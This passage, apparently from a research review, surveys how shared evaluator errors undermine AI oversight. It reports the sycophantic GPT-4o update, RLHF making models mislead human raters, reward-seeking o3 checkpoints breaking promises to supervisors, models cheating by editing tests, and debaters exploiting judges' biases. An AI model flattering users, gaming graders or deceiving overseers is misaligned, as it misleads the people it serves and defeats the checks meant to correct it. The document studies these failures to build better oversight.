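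Combining routing with assistance did not solve the problem either. Routing removed most of the benefit of assistance on items the AI got right, because the system usually kept the AI's verdict anyway. Some of the harm remained on items the AI got wrong, where accuracy was 7.2 points lower when raters had seen candidate answers than when they had worked alone. Raters who used subtask delegation also reported more confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. The resulting system was 0.5 points less accurate than one with unassisted raters, but the difference could be chance.

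## Training against shared errors: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and controlled experiments

Shi and colleagues tested evaluators on a fixed set of items. In training, the evaluators' verdicts change the items, because high-scoring outputs become more likely. A flaw that the evaluators wrongly reward can therefore start out rare and become common during training.

### How a rare flaw becomes common

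The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an invented statistic, and every evaluator scores those answers above all the others. The chance that 100 candidates include at least one is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

So a flaw found in 1% of answers appears in 63% of the answers the developer keeps. With 10 candidates the share is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. If the developer then trains the model to imitate the kept answers, the next round of search starts with a model that produces made-up statistics in most of its answers.

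Measuring the evaluators' errors beforehand would give little warning. Suppose two evaluators are each wrong on 10% of ordinary answers, both miss the invented statistics, and their other errors are independent. The phi correlation between their errors is only 0.09, but after a search over 100 candidates, both are wrong on at least 63% of the answers kept.

A panel protects against flaws that only one member rewards. Suppose each of three evaluators has a different weakness, and each weakness affects an independent, random 1% of answers. A bad answer wins a majority only if it exploits at least two of these weaknesses. About 0.03% of answers do, so a search over 100 candidates has about a 3% chance of finding one.

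Reinforcement learning has a similar effect but changes the model itself. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which λ is the strength of the penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / λ)

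If evaluators score flawed answers d points higher than similar answers without the flaw, training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e^(d/λ). Starting from 1%, the share of flawed answers rises to 11% when d/λ is 2.5, to 60% when it is 5 and to 99.6% when it is 10. Halving the penalty λ doubles d/λ, so a fairly modest change in the training settings can make an occasional flaw appear in most answers.

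Averaging several reward models helps if they overrate different things. Suppose d/λ is 5 for one reward model, and four others score the flaw correctly. The average overrates the flaw by a fifth as much, and 2.7% of answers are flawed after training instead of 60%. If all five overrate it equally, 60% of answers are still flawed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that as a developer adds reward models whose errors average out to zero, the trained model approaches the one a perfect reward would have produced, but errors the reward models share remain.

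### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two published accounts, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

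OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data.

The update then went through several checks. Apart from safety tests, which mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, there were three:

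| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the staff explicitly reported sycophancy in hands-on testing, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective warnings against good test results, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

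By Sunday, April 27, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The two accounts explain the failure slightly differently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published three days later, describes several changes that OpenAI believed had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs signal had probably added to the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

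OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

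### Were OpenAI's signals independent?

The A/B test was probably not independent of the new training signal. OpenAI describes its A/B tests as measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. If users tend to click thumbs-up when ChatGPT agrees with them, that tendency raises both the reward in training and the score in the test, and testing on more users would not have removed this bias.

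This is an inference from how OpenAI describes its methods, because the company did not publish the weights of its reward signals or show how closely they matched the A/B results. Its accounts do establish the order of events, including which signal it added, what the checks showed, and why it released the update. The cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, it would have needed to train the same update without that signal and compare the two versions. Neither account reports such a comparison.

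The offline tests failed in a different way. They didn't reward sycophancy, but none of them measured it, so their good results couldn't show whether it had increased. OpenAI could fix that particular gap by adding a test, but only because it now knew to look for sycophancy.

The staff testers were probably the most independent check. They spent a long time with the model and judged it partly against the company's written principles, while an ordinary user might approve an answer because it was pleasant. The testers' warning was vague, but it deserved more weight than a simple count of two good results against one doubtful one would give it, because one of the good results probably shared a bias with the training signal and the other did not measure the problem.

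Selection for agreeable models may also have happened before the final checks. OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes separately before combining them, and that each of the main changes in this update had looked beneficial on its own. If user ratings help decide which changes to keep, a developer can end up selecting agreeable models even when the reward signal contains no user ratings. To keep the final check independent, the developer therefore has to exclude it from these earlier decisions as well as from training.

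Later feedback might be less biased than immediate reactions. In *RLHS* (2025), people or models give feedback after seeing the simulated consequences of an AI's advice. In its human study, a model trained on this hindsight feedback was more useful to participants than one trained on immediate feedback, and they also rated it more highly in hindsight. But each session took about five minutes, so the study can't show whether the method would prevent sycophancy that does harm over weeks of conversation.

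### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The GPT-4o incident has no reference labels, so it can't show how often users approved of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. It used small, now obsolete models, and later critics found serious problems with part of the experiment.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

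Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model fitted to public votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This rule imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

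| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often raters approved outputs | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after training | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters' overall error rate, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

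True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply trying less hard.

The programming task shows most clearly how a reward can share raters' errors. The raters' verdicts correlated with the reward's at 0.59, almost as closely as with each other's (0.63), but with true correctness at only 0.49. Raters were therefore likely to accept a program that exploited the weakness of the two-test reward.

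Some faulty programs from the trained model passed all the tests that raters wrote, although training had never used those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made its error easy to find. The trained model's faulty programs were generally harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

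Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which for programming meant passing every test in the benchmark. Accuracy improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it did with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the misleading outputs came largely from those rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Problems with the question-answering experiment

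Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the question-answering models had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the passages. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

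Under those conditions, a model can't find the right answer and a reward model can't recognise it, so more persuasive writing is almost the only way to score higher. The experimenters built this shared blind spot into the setup.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they removed the restored text but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, while the newer model or the reasoning seems to have prevented the decline.

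*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This is a fair thing to study, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and described its methods as standard practice. Its question-answering results are better evidence about what happens when a reward model can't check the facts than about ordinary training.

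The programming result is more credible. The training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But raters became better calibrated when judging programs from the model trained on true correctness. If that run had the same length limits, as seems likely, the limits alone don't explain why raters approved so many faulty programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation for either task.

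They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly Wen and colleagues' results support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. These results measure the model's language, so they don't show how many people it would deceive.

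### Groups of reward models

If one reward model is easy to exploit, a developer can train against several at once. This is like using a voting panel, but it tests the panel harder because training shifts the model's outputs towards whatever the panel overrates. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how different the reward models need to be.

They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies had different random seeds, which determined their starting parameters and the sample of web text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds, to produce 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built two kinds of group, each with five members:

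- In a pretraining group, every member came from a different pretrained copy.
- In a fine-tuning group, all members came from the same pretrained copy and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on the outputs that scored highest. When two reward models built from different pretrained copies each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

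Eisenstein and colleagues compared the groups on summarising Reddit posts. For each group, they chose whichever of many summaries had the highest average score, then had a larger reward model compare it with a summary from the original model.

| What chose the summary | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning group | 87.3% |
| Pretraining group | 90.0% |

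Pretraining groups did better because their members were less likely to overrate the same outputs. When one reward model rated an answer highest, others from the same pretrained copy also scored it highly, but those from other copies scored it significantly lower. The members of a fine-tuning group start from the same internal representation of language, so they tend to respond to unusual text in the same way. Averaging their scores therefore leaves much of the error in place.

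The experiment partly separates training data from the other sources of shared error, since the architecture and preference data stayed the same. But each pretraining seed changed both the starting parameters and the text, so it isn't clear which mattered more. All the copies also drew their text from the same large collection, and models trained on very different sources might differ more.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test than choosing among finished answers because it moved the model further from its starting point. In some runs, the scores used in training kept rising while the larger reward model's scores fell. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with pretraining groups.

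The larger reward model was a biased judge because it had learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data, to judge the outputs. Groups of reward models still beat single ones by PaLM 2's ratings, but those ratings also showed more cases in which further training made the outputs worse. A developer who relied only on the larger reward model would have been too optimistic about the result.

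### Flaws that every reward model rewarded

Even pretraining groups failed when all their members rewarded the same flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such changes in the trained models' outputs:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied much more of the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
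- The news summaries also left out numbers.

The last two changes make sense because a short, vague summary makes few claims that could be wrong. Every reward model gave such summaries higher scores, so using groups of models helped little on that task, and pretraining groups did about as well as fine-tuning groups.

The bias towards lists is more surprising, because lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. A developer who checked the data for this bias would not have found it. People do seem to like lists in some other comparisons, but here the bias apparently came from how the reward models generalised. The data did contain a slight preference for length and copying, which training greatly exaggerated.

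Eisenstein and colleagues also tried a more cautious way of combining scores, which subtracted points when the reward models disagreed. This can't prevent a flaw that all the reward models score highly. Disagreement tends to be a useful warning for outputs similar to the reward models' training data. For less similar outputs, the reward models can all make the same error with little disagreement, and training can push a model toward such outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite their proof about shared errors as an explanation for this result.

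### Models that aim for the grader's approval

In the examples so far, a model only has to find by chance a flaw that scores well. A more capable model might learn a general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or any other process that scores the outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking.

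In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Examples like this don't show how common the behaviour is, and a model may suspect that such an obvious conflict is a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They made two copies of each model:

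1. One learned that the grader rewards a behaviour and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. The other learned the same facts with the two parties swapped.

They then gave both copies the same tasks. If the first copy shows the behaviour much more often than the second, the model is following the grader over the other party. Including the other party matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users and developers like it too.

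Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one o3 training run that included no safety training. They began with harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tasks but weak or mixed on others.

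They also tested honesty with a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor not to use a certain tool.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | 24% | 9% |
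| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

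Reward-seeking could make separate evaluators fail together. If a model behaves honestly because it thinks a test rewards honesty, it can pass several honesty tests without showing the developer what it does when it expects a different reward. A reward-seeking model might also work out what a whole panel of evaluators fails to check, instead of finding the gap by trial and error. Højmark and colleagues did not train models against several judges, so their experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

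They checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding habit, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly, which is some evidence that the measure tracks a real tendency.

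The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But the comparison between checkpoints is more reliable than any single figure, because a flaw in the documents that favoured one party would have affected both the early and late versions. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement during training. Developers could treat a sudden rise in grader-following as a sign that their graders have started to reward something unintended, though no one has yet shown that the rise would appear early enough to help.

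## Debate protocols for a judge with systematic errors

A model trained against a panel of judges can score well by exploiting any mistake they all make. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent with a reason to expose such mistakes. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater earns a reward for winning, so it gains by pointing out its opponent's false claims. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

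Debate can fail when human and model judges share a bias. Suppose people side with a certain kind of false claim 60% of the time, even after hearing a good rebuttal. A model trained to imitate their verdicts will do the same, and if it scores most of the debates, training will reward debaters for defending such claims. If the developer then asks people to check a sample of the model's verdicts, they will mostly agree with them.

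Some biases partly cancel out in a debate. If judges favour long arguments, both debaters can write long ones, or the developer can set a word limit. A judge's misconception is harder to deal with, because it helps only the debater arguing for the wrong answer.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways debate could get worse as questions get harder. Judges might make more mistakes without favouring either side, or the truth might lose its advantage, so that debaters increasingly argue for false claims. Only the second failure rewards dishonesty. Most debate experiments can't distinguish between the two because they measure whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not whether the judge found the real flaw.

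### Judges who lack information

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Debaters read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see, then argued for two different answers to a question about it. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were real. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

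| What the judge had | People right | Model judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 32 arguments and keeping the one that another model expected to convince the judge. This made the model judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This suggests that pressure to persuade can also push models to be right when they face an opponent, at least if the opponent can quote real evidence.

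As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments, so the researchers limited argument length. Model judges also sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-4-Turbo could be more than 98% confident in both verdicts. The paper describes human judges' position bias as minimal in one place and similar to GPT-4-Turbo's in another.

People were underconfident when judging debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. A developer could use the human judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to keep. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and people were right on 94% of those.

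Asking GPT-4-Turbo to judge each debate three times and taking the majority verdict raised its accuracy by 4 points, but further votes added nothing. We would expect this if voting removed the model's random errors but left its systematic ones.

Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 569 examples from earlier debates between people. Training on the correct answers made it more accurate, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. They think this imitation interfered with the model's own deliberation. The experiment does not show whether the model learned the judges' biases.

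The judges in this experiment mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply. A second 2024 study, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate still did better than consultancy overall, but was little better than asking the judge to answer directly. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues also report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could search the web, gained nothing from a one-turn debate.

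### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge may find it harder to give up a false belief than to learn something new. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

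| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, one adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical judges, one adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over a single adviser was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be due to chance). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, and the difference arose because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept it. An adviser that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat, as the experiments on confirmation bias showed.

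People were overconfident in these debates, unlike in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that human judges are generally underconfident and correct for it.

Carro and colleagues tested weaker beliefs on less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. In one debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both for the true claim that a European reactor had set a record for fusion energy and for the false claim that it had never sustained a reaction. About half the judges in each condition started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one session, so none could learn from earlier ones.

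| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. However, people began below the 50% they would have scored by guessing, and more than half of their gain only brought them up to that level. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 92 people, which is too few to show that their final accuracy of 57.6% is better than chance. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

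Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give model judges true or false beliefs about each topic. Debate tended to strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures may partly reflect how each model handled the instruction to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave it strong enough reasons to change its mind.

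Panel discussion did not reliably correct judges' errors. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with minority judges abandoning right answers 18.7% of the time and correcting wrong ones 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of identical judges became slightly less accurate. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

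Voting worked better than discussion for human judges. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. In a separate condition, discussing the debate with other judges left individual accuracy almost unchanged.

### Arguments aimed at the judge's biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one debater uses rhetoric designed to exploit biases. Two models debated who had committed the crime in a detective story. One accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In altered versions of the debate, one side repeatedly returned to a first impression, used faulty logic, added jargon or argued at greater length. Both sides could read the same story and rebut each other.

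The rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 human judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

The researchers kept only altered debates that swayed at least one of six model judges towards the side using the rhetoric and swayed none away from it. The same debates then swayed people, which is some evidence that people and models share these weaknesses. Comparing them with debates that had not swayed the models would give better evidence. If the pattern holds, a debater trained against a model judge could learn tricks that also work on people.

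Human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap could reflect position bias or differences between the stories, because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order in every version. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the correct side went first.

Of the judges who could say afterwards which side had used the rhetoric, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of those who could not. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, though careful judges may already focus on it and be more accurate for other reasons.

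None of these debaters had been trained to win. The first results from training debaters are mixed, according to Carro and colleagues' summary. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in the reward less after debate training than after standard training on AI feedback. In another 2026 experiment, debate training improved accuracy on maths problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

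### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In May 2025, Irving proposed a method that assumes the human judge has systematic errors and is meant to stop debaters from benefiting from them. It applies to debates that break a claim into a tree of smaller questions, with a person answering the questions at the ends of the branches. One debater, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it.

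1. The developer assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than that fraction.
3. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her claim still holds.

If a false claim depends on questions the person answered wrongly, Bob can choose those questions and correct the answers. He can also overwrite correct answers, so a true claim holds up only if it doesn't depend too heavily on a few answers. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would still hold if the answers to any set of questions, up to the limit, were wrong.

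Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 0.2%, so the person is wrong on at most two questions. Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice claims that a bridge can carry a heavy lorry, which requires both the deck and the supports to be strong enough. The person answers five questions about each part, based on different measurements, and the majority answer decides whether that part is strong enough. All five answers about the deck are "yes", so Bob concentrates on the supports.

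| True answers about the supports | Person's answers | After Bob overwrites two | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes | 5 yes | 3 yes, 2 no | True and accepted |
| 2 yes, 3 no | 4 yes, 1 no | 2 yes, 3 no | False and rejected |
| 4 yes, 1 no | 4 yes, 1 no | 2 yes, 3 no | True but rejected |

An ordinary debate would accept the claim in all three cases. In the second case, Bob corrects two human errors, and in the third he overwrites two correct answers. The person's answers are the same in both cases, so the protocol has to reject the claim in both to be safe. Alice could win the third case by finding more measurements that support her claim.

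A real debate could involve too many questions for Bob to list the ones he rejects. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the claim. The developer can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given question, then reset him so that his answers don't depend on what came before. Before the debate, the developer tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he stays within the limit. With ε at 1%, he should reject at most about 10 out of 1,000. Cliff has the difficult task of working out in advance which answers will matter. Irving also leaves open what the protocol guarantees when debaters have limited computing power.

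### Where the errors are

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked Irving how anyone could measure ε. Besides expert checks, Irving suggested that a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but it doesn't show that people's actual error rate is below that limit. If useful work stops at 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the protocol isn't safe.

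Dai's second objection was that Bob might have too much power. Dai imagined replacing the person with an oracle that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the claim is about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers, so Bob could overwrite them all. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle.

The bridge example has the same problem on a larger scale. With a million possible questions and ε at 1%, Bob could overwrite 10,000 answers, including all ten that Alice's claim depends on.

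Dai's objection depends on Bob choosing his set after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff. Making Bob choose beforehand would stop him from targeting that claim. But he would then have to predict people's mistakes on every subject, which seems unrealistic for any debater with limited time.

Irving raised a related problem himself. The fraction ε depends on which questions are counted, and trained debaters may steer towards the ones people get wrong. People could be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet but on most of those that come up in debates. The protocol therefore works differently depending on how the developer measures ε:

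- If ε refers to ordinary questions, people may well meet the limit, and Bob can correct all their errors. But he may also be able to overwrite everything a true claim depends on.
- If ε refers to the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overwrite only a small share of them. But the developer then has to show that people are usually right on questions chosen by skilled debaters.
- If the assumption about people refers to ordinary questions but Bob's limit refers to debate questions, false claims can win, because Bob may be unable to correct enough errors.

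The second option is probably the easiest to test. Developers can record the questions that trained debaters ask and have experts check a random sample. They would need to repeat the checks as training changed the debaters' behaviour, and the checks would still miss errors that the experts shared.

### Many studies with the same flaw

Even if a person answers every small question correctly, the answers can be hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue in a May 2026 paper that this difficulty makes existing oversight protocols unsuitable for judging whether an advanced AI is safe. They consider a plan in which AI agents research the safety of the next model, then combine the results into an estimate of the probability that that model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

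For example, ten papers might each provide evidence that a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading. Someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if every paper accurately reports its own results and uncertainty.

A simple calculation illustrates the size of the error. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes every test, while a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of danger to about 0.1%:

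0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.001

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a dangerous model pass them all. The probability that a dangerous model passes all ten is then 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1, or about 0.101. After ten passes, the probability of danger is:

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 0.092

That is 9.2%, about 90 times higher. More tests of the same kind could never bring it below 9.1%.

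Debate, as originally proposed, breaks a claim into a chain of deductive steps, so one false step is enough to refute it. In a safety assessment, the answer to each smaller question is a probability, and there may be no false step to find. A debater could point out that the ten papers share an assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how likely that assumption is to be wrong and how much each paper depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues make the same criticism of other methods that split a task into parts.

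Irving's protocol could help if the shared assumption appeared as a question in the tree, because Bob could then overwrite that one answer. If nobody had stated the assumption, Bob would have to overwrite the conclusions of all ten papers, which might exceed his limit.

Shared errors can also follow complicated patterns. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can be related even when no two of them are correlated, and that a new model can change how papers are related. If the model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

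One proposal is to test AI agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes, and to develop protocols that account for correlation. Another is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people could check properly. The agent would score well if another agent could use those studies to predict the conclusions of the original papers. This would make the work easier to review, but if the original papers shared a flaw, studies that predicted their conclusions well might have the same flaw.

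In the LessWrong discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, one commenter compares the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period when house prices only rose, so more careful use of the same data would not have revealed the danger. Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, suggests measuring how many relevant situations the tests cover. This could reveal missing tests, but the commenter accepts that it wouldn't solve the problem of combining correlated evidence.

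A third commenter thinks the paper overstates the risk of overconfidence. People know that AI-generated research can be unreliable, so they will give it less weight, and a million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity.

Giving every paper less weight doesn't solve a shared flaw. In the example above, a cautious reader might assume that a dangerous model passes each test 80% of the time instead of 50%. After ten passes, the reader would estimate a 9.7% probability that the model is dangerous, close to the correct 9.2%. After 50 passes, the estimate would fall to about 0.001%, while the correct figure would still be about 9.1%. The reader needs to discount the papers as a group, which requires knowing what they have in common.

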